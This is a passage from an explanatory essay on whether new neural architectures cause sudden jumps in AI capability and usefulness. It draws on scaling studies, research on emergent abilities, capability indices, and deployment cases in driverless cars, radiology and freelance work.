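All the designs were transformers, starting with GPT-2's, so the test doesn't cover the switch from LSTMs. It does show that architecture has mattered little since, at least in small models. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering probably helps small models more than large ones, which can train on poor text without much harm. The result also depends on which text is used. The Pile, a well-known collection, did worse than the 2019 text, perhaps because its patents and legal opinions helped little with general questions. Larger experiments also suggest a smaller effect. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at $10^{20}$ to $10^{22}$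 operations in which one new collection gave a 10× gain, but most common collections of web text were within a factor of three of one another.

### Vision and speech

Vision has no single design with a lead like the transformer's. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained well-known image classifiers and measured how much compute each needed to do as well as AlexNet. By 2019 the best needed 44 times less. The saving doubled every 16 months and came from a series of designs:

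| Design | Total saving over AlexNet | Share of the 44× |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 4.3× | 39% |
| MobileNet (2017) | 11× | 25% |
| ShuffleNet, first version (2017) | 21× | 17% |
| ShuffleNet, second version (2018) | 25× | 5% |
| EfficientNet (2019) | 44× | 15% |

These designs saved compute in different ways. GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer passes through the photographs than AlexNet, but each pass took more than twice as much computation. ShuffleNet needed about four times fewer passes, and each took 5.5 times less computation. Hernandez and Brown attribute the 44× saving to several ideas, including sparser connections, a new kind of normalisation and the shortcuts that ResNet introduced.

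Some of the 44× saving comes from the training recipe. Hernandez and Brown kept AlexNet's original learning-rate schedule, which lowers the rate in sudden steps, but gave the newer networks a smooth one. The smooth schedule often increased a network's measured saving by a factor of two to four, which would be between 18% and 37% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total also depends on when AlexNet's training ends. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and stopping there would have reduced the saving to 30×.

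Andrej Karpathy ran a cleaner test of the training recipe when he rebuilt Yann LeCun's 1989 handwriting reader at its original size. Ho and colleagues report that a modern loss function, a modern optimiser and better protection against overfitting cut the network's error rate by 60%. This is consistent with AlexNet's dependence on dropout.

In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021), Droppo and Elibol made the same comparison for speech that Gundlach's team later made for text. They trained LSTMs and transformers at Amazon on 23,000 hours of voice commands. The networks learned to predict the next moments of sound. This objective differs from wav2vec 2.0's, but it also needs no transcripts. The transformer's curve was again steeper, with an exponent of 0.197 against the LSTM's 0.167, and both had the same irreducible loss. Halving the reducible loss took 34 times as much compute for a transformer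 and 64 times as much for an LSTM.

The LSTM was better at small sizes. With these exponents, the transformer's gain grows by only about 40% for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute, which is slower than in text. Droppo and Elibol did not test whether a lower loss led to better transcripts, but their result makes it unlikely that wav2vec 2.0 succeeded because it reached a level of compute at which transformers suddenly pull ahead.

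### Most of the gain without a threshold

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, one architecture produced most of the gain from better methods in language. That sounds like the threshold claim, but the curves behind it are smooth. With the fitted constants, the losses of an LSTM and a well-balanced 2017-style transformer are as follows:

| Training compute (operations) | LSTM's loss | Transformer's loss | Extra compute the LSTM needs to catch up |
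|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{15}$ | 5.82 | 5.36 | 6× |
| $10^{17}$ | 4.78 | 4.20 | 29× |
| $10^{19}$ | 4.02 | 3.43 | 130× |
| $10^{21}$ | 3.46 | 2.91 | 600× |
| $10^{23}$ | 3.04 | 2.57 | 2,700× |

Only the first row lies within the range of the LSTM experiments. The transformer's lead in loss stays at about half a point throughout, so there is no budget at which it suddenly starts to work. The compute needed to close that gap rises from 6× to 2,700×.

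Growing compute can also make one invention look like many. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a lab that trains the same transformer design every year on a larger budget. Its methods seem to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but show no improvement over the previous year's transformer. A forecaster who sees steady gains in efficiency might therefore expect new inventions to keep arriving, even though most of the gains come from the transformer.

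A defender of the threshold claim can argue that a field jumps from one curve to the other when it changes designs. At $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ operations, the switch lowers the loss as much as using 29 to 130 times more compute would. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest compute budgets grew 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, the switch equalled between two and three and a half years of growth in compute, which is close to the lower estimates of AlexNet's jump.

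But this jump came in 2017 and 2018, about five years before large numbers of people began using language models. In language, the second and third premises of the threshold claim, that one architecture caused the jump and that the jump made the modality usable, therefore refer to different events. The transformer made every later increase in compute more valuable, but developers still had to make those increases.

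It is harder to say how long language models would have taken without the transformer. At 4.2-fold growth a year, budgets take about four years to grow by a factor of 352, and less than a year and a half to grow by a factor of 7.2. Four years is longer than the couple of years that the gradual view allows, but it is much shorter than a decade and is not the insurmountable lead that the strong form of the second premise requires.

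Four years could be too low, because a count of operations doesn't measure how quickly chips can perform them. An LSTM has to finish one token before it starts the next, while a transformer can train on all the tokens in a passage at once. Patel and Han argue that better model designs have been valuable mainly because they made very large amounts of compute usable, which their own measurements don't capture. Without the transformer, companies might not have been able to use such large compute budgets, or willing to pay for them. The delay would have been shorter if somebody had found another design that trains in parallel, which is quite possible given that the whole field was looking for ways to use more chips.

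## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

A model's loss can fall smoothly while its abilities change suddenly, as happened with GPT-3's arithmetic. Such changes matter when forecasting progress in a modality where every system still fails. The failures could mean that the field needs a new architecture, as the threshold claim suggests, or that current models are too small or have had too little training.

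### Emergent abilities

Abilities that appear suddenly as models grow are usually called emergent, a term from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022). They call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. The score stays close to random guessing as models grow, then climbs well above it. Extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted the climb.

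One example comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including mathematics, history and law. GPT-3 and two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, did no better than guessing on average when trained with about $10^{22}$ operations or fewer. With 30 to 50 times as much compute, they did far better.

The same ability can appear at different model sizes. GPT-3 started to solve one set of arithmetic problems at 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA at 68 billion. On MMLU, Gopher needed 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla only 70 billion, with similar compute. How a model is trained can matter even more. Wei and colleagues list four- and five-digit addition as an ability that GPT-3 gained only at 175 billion parameters. But other researchers fine-tuned LaMDA models to write out their working, which helped with eight-digit addition starting at 40 million parameters.

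Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is the most useful case for judging the threshold claim. GPT-3 did no better than guessing at any size when its prompt contained one example. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective caused the failure, and suggested trying a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat guessing without that change, using 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's training compute. A forecaster who concluded from GPT-3's failure that the task needed a new architecture would have been wrong.

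### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that most of these jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability $p$. If the errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability $p^{10}$:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
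|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.7 barely changes the score, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.95 increases the score from about 3% to 60%. A test that gives no credit for partly correct answers would hide the early progress and make the later progress look sudden.

To connect this to model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters, $N$. The chance of getting a token right is $e^{-\text{loss}}$, so an answer of $n$ tokens is fully right with probability

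$$A(N) = \exp\left(-n\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{-a}\right)$$

where $c$ and $a$ are positive constants. Multiplying $N$ by $n^{1/a}$ cancels the $n$, so a longer answer produces the same curve, shifted towards larger models. If $a$ is 0.5, a ten-token answer needs a model 100 times larger than a one-token answer does for the same accuracy. Small models can therefore seem to have no ability at all on long answers when they are already improving on short ones.

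Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether arithmetic ability appears suddenly as models grow, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on GPT-3 models of several sizes. They replaced accuracy with token edit distance, which is roughly the number of tokens that must be changed to correct an answer. Measured this way, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. The researchers also set the models more problems, since a model with an accuracy of 0.1% will usually get none right out of 100. With enough problems, even the smallest model did better than chance.

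Schaeffer and colleagues looked at abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tests. Over 92% of the cases used one of two scoring methods. The first requires the answer to match the correct text exactly. The second gives a one if the model puts the most probability on the correct option and a zero otherwise. With two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 49% to 51% therefore changes the score from zero to one. The jumps in LaMDA's scores under the second method disappeared when the researchers used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

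"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" shows that image networks can appear to gain abilities suddenly if they are scored strictly enough. The researchers chose vision because, as far as they knew, nobody had seen abrupt changes there as models grew. Emergent abilities are therefore weak support for the threshold claim in vision, one of its three precedents.

Token errors are not fully independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, and an improvement can still be large when measured with a smoother score. If the answers to GPT-3's three-digit sums had three independent digits, a rise from 8% to 80% of answers correct would mean a rise from about 44% to 93% of digits correct. That is still a large gain between two neighbouring model sizes, although the smaller model no longer appears almost unable to add.

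### Jumps under smoother scores

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved even among small models whose scores were close to chance. But the loss did not predict the model size at which the scores would rise sharply.

Some sudden changes also appear when performance is scored differently. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracks models during training on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all begin to improve when the loss on general text falls below a certain level. This is more a change in slope than a jump, but all-or-nothing marking cannot have caused it. Developers can reach that level of loss by using more or better data as well as by building a larger model.

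*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a stricter kind of threshold. A transformer cannot solve the paper's retrieval problem without a minimum number of layers, which rises with the problem's difficulty. Changing the scoring method cannot remove this limit. But adding layers of the same type makes a network larger without changing its design, so even a hard limit can be a matter of size.

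*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) uses continuous measurements from inside the network because scores can mislead, and it still reports discontinuous behaviour. Scoring probably explains many of the published jumps, but some abilities do appear abruptly.

### The role of chance in training

Most graphs of emergent abilities show one model at each size, because training a large model is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many small models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

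| Task | Seeds per setting | What the test required |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 200 | Adding 40-digit numbers after training on up to 35 digits |
| Counting | 250 | Sequences of length 60 after training on lengths up to 30 |
| MMLU | 80 | Answering multiple-choice questions |
| English grammar | 80 | Turning statements into questions by the correct rule |

At many network sizes, most runs had either high or low accuracy, with few in between. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain size. But the share of runs that succeeded, which Zhao and colleagues defined as more than 20% accuracy, mostly rose gradually as the networks grew. The average accuracy of the successful runs also rose gradually.

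These probabilities changed suddenly only once, when the networks reached three layers and some runs first succeeded. Networks with one layer always failed, however wide they were. Zhao and colleagues take this point as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes, so a lab that trained only one network at each size could easily have put the threshold too high.

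Suppose a lab trains one model at each of five sizes, each twice as large as the last, and the chances of success are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The first success is most likely to come at the third size, but with a probability of only 32%. It has a 10% chance of coming at the smallest size and a 9% chance of coming at the largest, which is 16 times bigger. If several labs did this, each would see a sharp jump, but at different sizes.

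Zhao and colleagues also checked whether strict scoring had produced the two groups. For addition, they replaced accuracy with the highest loss on any single token of the answer. This score changes continuously, but the results still formed two groups.

For MMLU, they took two small Qwen models from Alibaba, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the models on news articles mixed with exam questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored almost zero because they did not give valid answers. At 10%, some copies still scored almost zero, while others scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. When questions made up more than 20% of the mixture, all 80 copies scored around 25% or higher. The larger model did so consistently when questions made up 10%,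 so adding exam questions and using a larger model had similar effects.

The grammar test shows that failures can also become more systematic as networks grow. The training examples were consistent with both the correct English rule and a simpler rule based on word order. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70% and applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored zero because they always applied the word-order rule.

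These networks are small, and the MMLU experiment mainly tests whether a damaged model can relearn how to answer multiple-choice questions, so it is weak evidence about knowledge or reasoning in the largest models. But it does show that one training run per size is not enough to locate a threshold.

### A possible mechanism

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, argues that the shape of a score curve cannot settle whether an ability is emergent. The survey calls for researchers to find a mechanism inside the network and test whether changing it changes the ability. According to the survey, nobody has done this for most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued.

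*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a few simple abilities in Pythia, a family of open language models with copies saved throughout training. It covers five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each.

One task was to continue a sequence that the model had seen once. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, although the timing varied between seeds. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. Since probability is a continuous score, all-or-nothing scoring did not cause this jump.

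The jump seems to come from changes in the model's attention heads, the parts of each layer that weight the earlier tokens. Continuing a repeated sequence requires some heads that attend to the previous token and others that attend to whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared. Two of the heads involved spread their attention almost evenly before the jump and had the required patterns after it.

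To test this explanation, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns from a copy of the model saved just after the jump and put them into a copy saved just before it. Replacing the patterns in up to 16 attention heads gave the earlier copy most of the later one's performance. The rest of the network was therefore almost ready before the jump, and the missing attention patterns had been limiting its performance.

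An artificial puzzle suggests why such patterns can take so long to learn. The network sees 16 bits and has to predict new ones, each of which depends on whether the sum of three particular input bits is odd or even. There are 560 ways to choose three bits from 16, and knowing only two of the right ones is no better than guessing. The network's loss therefore stayed flat for long periods and fell in steps as it found each set of bits. When Baherwani and colleagues pushed its attention towards the right bits, it learned smoothly and almost immediately.

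Architecture can affect this search. MLP-Mixer, which combines information across positions using fixed learned weights instead of attention, solved the puzzle about ten times faster than a transformer. But it did worse than the transformer on a second puzzle, where the relevant information was always in neighbouring cells of the previous state. Mamba, Gated DeltaNet and RWKV did worse than the transformer on both. The Pythia models gained their abilities suddenly without any change of design, although a defender of the threshold claim can fairly say that the right design might bring an ability forward by years. Baherwani and colleagues tested only elementary abilities in models with fewer than a billion parameters, so the same mechanism may not explain more advanced ones.

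### From sudden skills to steady totals

Many sudden gains can add up to steady progress if they happen at different times. Baherwani and colleagues cite a theory by Eric Michaud and others that a language model learns a great many separate skills, each of them abruptly, and that its loss falls smoothly because it reflects all of them together.

Suppose a field has 100 tasks and one reaches a score of 50% each month. Each task follows an S-shaped curve that takes about six months to rise from 5% to 95%. The table shows three of the tasks and the average of all 100:

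| Month | Task A | Task B | Task C | Average of 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 0% | 0% | 11.5% |
| 15 | 50% | 5% | 0% | 14.5% |
| 18 | 95% | 50% | 5% | 17.5% |
| 21 | 100% | 95% | 50% | 20.5% |
| 24 | 100% | 100% | 95% | 23.5% |

The average rises by one percentage point a month because each task reaches the score that the task one place ahead of it had a month earlier, so the total grows by exactly one solved task. The average would rise at the same rate even if each task went from zero to solved overnight.

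The result depends on the even spacing. If 20 of the tasks needed the same missing skill and improved sharply together, they would add about 20 points to the average in six months. A single architecture that made a whole modality usable should cause a similar visible jump, because many tasks would improve at once. A sudden rise on one task is much weaker evidence of such an architecture.

### Single benchmarks and general indices

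The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is one such total. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch built a similar index for mathematics using the formula

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-b)}}$$

where $P$ is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty and $k$ sets how steeply the chance rises. If ability grows steadily, the chance follows an S-curve centred on the question's difficulty. A question that goes from 5% to 95% over ten points of ability takes 20 months at six points a year, but less than nine months at 14. Faster progress therefore makes individual tests look more sudden even when ability rises in a straight line.

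Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. From June 2025 to June 2026, eight more models set new records, and none beat the previous record by more than about three points. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174 in November 2026, according to Epoch's newsletter of November 11. The trend gives 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1, so the model was about five months ahead of the trend but just inside the interval. A higher score does not necessarily make a model good enough for a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither model met Epoch's standard for an employee.

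Some individual benchmarks changed much faster. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a program can work out how to act in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. Claude Opus 5 was well ahead of other models that summer, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79%, a result Mowshowitz discusses in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, so a large part of a jump in score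 can come from the software around a model.

Both benchmarks started near zero because researchers build new tests to be hard for current models. A test that models already pass is not very informative. Low starting scores leave plenty of room for scores to rise sharply, and the tests that models solve soon afterwards get the most attention. A fair count would also include tests on which scores have stayed near zero or risen slowly.

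In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* reported that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had also been rising at a constant rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, was above the trend, and DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

### Whether new architectures caused the jumps

The ECI shows one break in its trend, in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. In that month, Epoch's trend lines are at about 132.6 for ordinary models and 137.3 for reasoning models. Ordinary models had been gaining about six points a year, so the 4.7-point gap equals roughly nine months of progress at that rate, compared with about four to six years for AlexNet. By November 2026, the reasoning trend was about 22 points above where the old trend would have been. The initial jump accounted for only about a fifth of that difference,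 and faster growth afterwards accounted for the rest.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures. It connects the acceleration with three changes that came within a few months of each other: more computation while answering, more reinforcement learning, and training models to write out their reasoning. The first changes how a model is run, the other two change how it is trained, and none requires a new architecture. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

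The explanations for the 2026 results don't point to a new architecture either. DeepMind credited compute and investment, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the models as upgrades to an existing line. This evidence is limited, because the leading companies publish little about their designs and could have changed them unannounced. Word in Context, the random-seed experiments and the Pythia models provide stronger evidence, because researchers know the designs involved, and abilities still appeared suddenly as networks grew or trained for longer.

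Abilities can therefore appear suddenly within a single architecture, so a jump does not by itself show that a new architecture was needed. A score of zero does not show that one is needed now, either. But more scale does not always help, since Zhao's one-layer networks never learned to add longer numbers however wide they became. To judge whether scale is likely to be enough, a forecaster can look for small gains on a continuous score and train several copies with different random seeds. If larger models improve on the continuous score or succeed in a growing share of runs, the present design may just need more time. If they do neither, a new architecture becomes more plausible, although poor data could produce the same result.

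## How steady improvement can make a system suddenly worth using

A system can become worth using without any jump in what it can do. Suppose a company is thinking of giving a task to a model that succeeds with probability $p$. Each success is worth $v$, each failure costs $c$, and each attempt costs $k$ to run. The average gain per attempt is

$$pv-(1-p)c-k$$

The company should use the model if this is above zero, which happens when

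$$p > \frac{c+k}{v+c}$$

The right-hand side is the deployment threshold. If $v$ is 10 and $k$ is 1, a task where failure costs 10 has a threshold of 11/20, or 55%. If failure costs 90, the threshold is 91/100, or 91%.

| Success rate | Gain per attempt if failure costs 10 | Gain per attempt if failure costs 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | −41 |
| 60% | 1 | −31 |
| 80% | 5 | −11 |
| 90% | 7 | −1 |
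| 95% | 8 | 4 |
| 99% | 8.8 | 8 |

The company can accept a failure rate of up to 45% for the first task and 9% for the second. If the model's failure rate halves every two years, the second task becomes worthwhile about 4.6 years after the first. Using an early voice assistant was closer to the first task, since a misheard request usually wasted only a few seconds.

The threshold is higher if an existing method already does the job well. If that method yields a net gain of 5 per attempt, the model has to beat 5 instead of zero, and the thresholds rise to 80% and 96%. Checking can lower the threshold. Suppose a person can check each result at a cost of 2 and catch mistakes early enough to cut the cost of failure from 90 to 10. The running cost rises to 3, but the threshold falls from 91% to 65%.

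Whether adoption looks sudden depends on how the thresholds of different tasks are spread. Imagine 100 tasks and a model whose success rate on all of them starts at 50% and rises by five percentage points a year. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, ten more tasks become worthwhile each year. If 80 of the thresholds lie between 88% and 92%, few tasks become worthwhile for more than seven years, and then those 80 do so within ten months. People who saw only the sales figures might reasonably mistake this steady improvement for a breakthrough.

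### Driverless cars

Some failures of a driverless taxi cost far more than others. Suppose a ride brings in $20 and costs $15 to run. If a failed pickup costs $30 in refunds and rescue, the company can afford one failed pickup in every ten rides. If a serious crash costs $10 million, it can afford only one crash in about two million rides. A car could therefore drive well enough to impress passengers many years before it was safe enough to deploy.

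The history of self-driving cars fits this pattern. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) recalls a 1987 talk that showed a self-driving car on a freeway outside Munich. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a driverless race across the Mojave Desert in 2004. No vehicle finished, and the best one covered just over seven miles. Five vehicles completed a 132-mile course the following year, and in 2007 six finished a contest on streets with other traffic. Brooks thinks the 2007 contest made people see such cars as practical.

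Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009. An online guide to the company's technology, *Waymo*, dates its first fully driverless rides to 2020, in Phoenix. Even then the service grew slowly at first. Waymo (2023) was still reporting on its first million driverless miles three years later, and the large numbers came after that:

| Date | Waymo's rides per week |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 |
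| October 2024 | 150,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | more than 400,000 |

eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* calculated that if Waymo kept up the pace of its first two years, when it grew 25-fold, it could reach a million rides a week by early 2026. Joshua Hong's *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026) puts the actual figure at less than half that. By October 2026 the service covered 15 US cities and, according to Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, had driven over 300 million miles without a driver (观点新媒体, *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里*, 2026). The fleets are still small. Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, about 100 in Dallas and a few dozen in Denver.

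Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Over the 271 million miles its cars had driven by June 2026, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Waymo's cars had about three, or 95% fewer. Because three is a small number, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%, but even 85% would be a very large improvement on human drivers. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, so the result may not apply elsewhere. The reduction was already 85% after 56 million miles.

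Running costs matter as well as safety. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that 48% of Waymo's miles in California carried no passenger in the third quarter of 2026. Remote staff helped a stopped car about four times per hundred rides. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several other businesses lost $2.05 billion that quarter on revenue of $372 million, according to Hong. Part of that loss pays for expansion, but the service may well have passed the threshold of being worth using for passengers before becoming worth running for Alphabet.

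Failures can also do more harm when they happen together. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars asked remote staff for confirmation at dark traffic lights, and the staff could not keep up. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, describes intersections blocked by waiting cars. One car stopped for a few minutes is a nuisance, but a dozen at the same junction can hold up an ambulance. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether driverless taxis make money.

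### Which architecture made the cars usable

Waymo's software changed considerably over these years, but no change coincided with the start of the service. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes an early system with many specialised models, including one that detected pedestrians and another that read traffic lights. Waymo gradually replaced them with fewer, larger ones.

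In October 2024, Waymo's head of research, Drago Anguelov, still called a combined "Waymo Foundation Model" an "opportunity" (Waymo, 2024). *Waymo Builds A Vision Based End-To-End Driving Model, Like Tesla/Wayve*, an article from about the same time, lists a model of that name among the tools already in the cars, so it is unclear when Waymo made the change. But by then Waymo was already giving 150,000 paid rides a week, four years after its first driverless rides.

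That same month, Waymo's researchers published EMMA, a research prototype that uses a single network built on Google's Gemini to turn camera images directly into a planned path. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that EMMA was poor at spatial reasoning and needed too much computation to run in the commercial fleet.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the later design, which has three main parts. A fast network combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with lasers. A slower model, trained using Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an open lane. A third network uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and plan the car's path. A separate layer of software checks the plan before the car follows it.

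Engineers train the three networks together, so an error in the final plan leads to corrections in all of them. According to Understanding AI, Anguelov points out that this "end-to-end" method is a training strategy, not an architecture. One of the most discussed changes in driverless cars is therefore partly a change in how the networks are trained. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) also credits sensors, detailed maps, simulation and experience on the road, which largely fits the gradual view.

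Deep learning may have been the real threshold, since nobody had a driverless taxi service without it. But deep learning covers many architectures, and eight years passed between AlexNet and the first driverless rides in Phoenix.

Tesla and the British company Wayve give the defender a better argument, since both are betting that a single end-to-end network can reach the same result much faster. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Waymo has an interest in saying so, and the question is still open. If a newcomer matched Waymo's safety record within a year or two using little more than one network, that would be the best example for the threshold claim since AlexNet.

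### Radiology

In 2017, a network called CheXNet, trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists on a benchmark test. That year, the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel said machine learning would soon put radiologists out of work, according to Medical Brief's *AI changing radiology, but not replacing human input* (2025).

Eight years later, Mousa reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that demand for radiologists had instead reached a record. Slashdot's summary of the article says that US training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered 1,208 places in 2025, 4% more than the year before. Average pay had risen by 48% since 2015, to $520,000, while consumer prices had risen by about 36%. The real increase was therefore closer to 9%, which is modest but the opposite of what Emanuel expected.

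The US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology. Most did one narrow job, such as flagging a possible stroke on a brain scan so that a radiologist reads it sooner, or marking suspicious areas on a mammogram. But only 48% of radiologists used AI at all, and AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* still put the figure at roughly half in 2026.

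One reason is that a model can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when a different hospital uses it. A model that fell from 95% to 75% would still be well above the 55% threshold in the earlier example, but far below the 91% one. A hospital could use it to decide which scans a radiologist reads first, but could not safely send patients home based on the model's output alone.

Radiologists spend only 36% of their time interpreting images. The rest includes talking to patients, teaching and administration. Even if a program read every scan perfectly, and the number of scans stayed the same, about two thirds of the work would remain.

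Some hospital executives think regulation is now the main obstacle to replacing radiologists with AI. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in 2026 that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", a claim that AuntMinnie disputes. Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI* quotes a narrower claim from David Lubarsky, another hospital chief, that AI reads essentially negative scans of low-risk patients correctly 99.97% of the time.

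Whether that is enough depends on the cost of a mistake. If an automatic reading saves $50 and a missed cancer costs $100,000, the threshold is 99.95% and the program passes. If a missed cancer costs $200,000, the threshold is 99.975% and the program just fails. Taken literally, Lubarsky's figure also covers only scans with almost nothing on them, so it doesn't measure how often the program would miss a tumour. Knowable Magazine distinguishes these missed cases from false alarms, which lead to further tests and worry. A hospital needs to know both rates before it can decide whether to use the program.

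### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. The score is the share of projects on which people judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's. Most benchmarks instead measure whether a model can answer a question, which leaves forecasters to guess whether anyone would pay for the work.

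In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5% on a test of complete, paid jobs. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%. A rise from one project in 40 to about two in five within 13 months is very fast for this kind of test.

It is harder to say whether the models crossed a threshold or improved steadily. About half of the rise in percentage points came between the 21% models and Fable 5.2, which looks like a jump. But progress is hard to see in percentages near zero, especially with all-or-nothing scoring. The odds of success are a fairer scale, because in the S-curve model behind Epoch's mathematics index, a steady gain in ability multiplies the odds by a constant factor. The odds rose about tenfold as the success rate went from 2.5% to 21%, then by a factor of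 2.6 as it went from 21% to 41.3%. On a logarithmic scale, about 70% of the improvement in the odds came before Fable 5.2.

For an individual client, though, steady improvement can bring an agent to the point where using it starts to save money. Suppose a freelancer charges $200, and running an agent and checking its work costs $30. A client who can try the agent first, and hire the freelancer if it fails, saves money on average if the agent succeeds more than 15% of the time. That client had no reason to use an agent at a 2.5% success rate but would save money at 21%, and Fable 5.2 only increased the savings.

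Another client can't judge the work and would lose $500 by relying on a bad result. With a running cost of $10, this client needs a success rate of 510/700, or 73%, so the agent isn't worth using yet. The average success rate also covers different kinds of work. If an agent nearly always succeeds at some projects and nearly always fails at others, a client who can tell them apart can start using it for the first kind long before the average reaches any threshold.

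### How long adoption takes

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that even large jumps in capability lead to slow economic change. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) distinguishes three stages: inventing a method, developing products that use it, and adoption, when people and companies change how they work. Each stage can only move so fast, so a sudden advance in methods need not cause a sudden change in how people work. They expect the full process to take decades.

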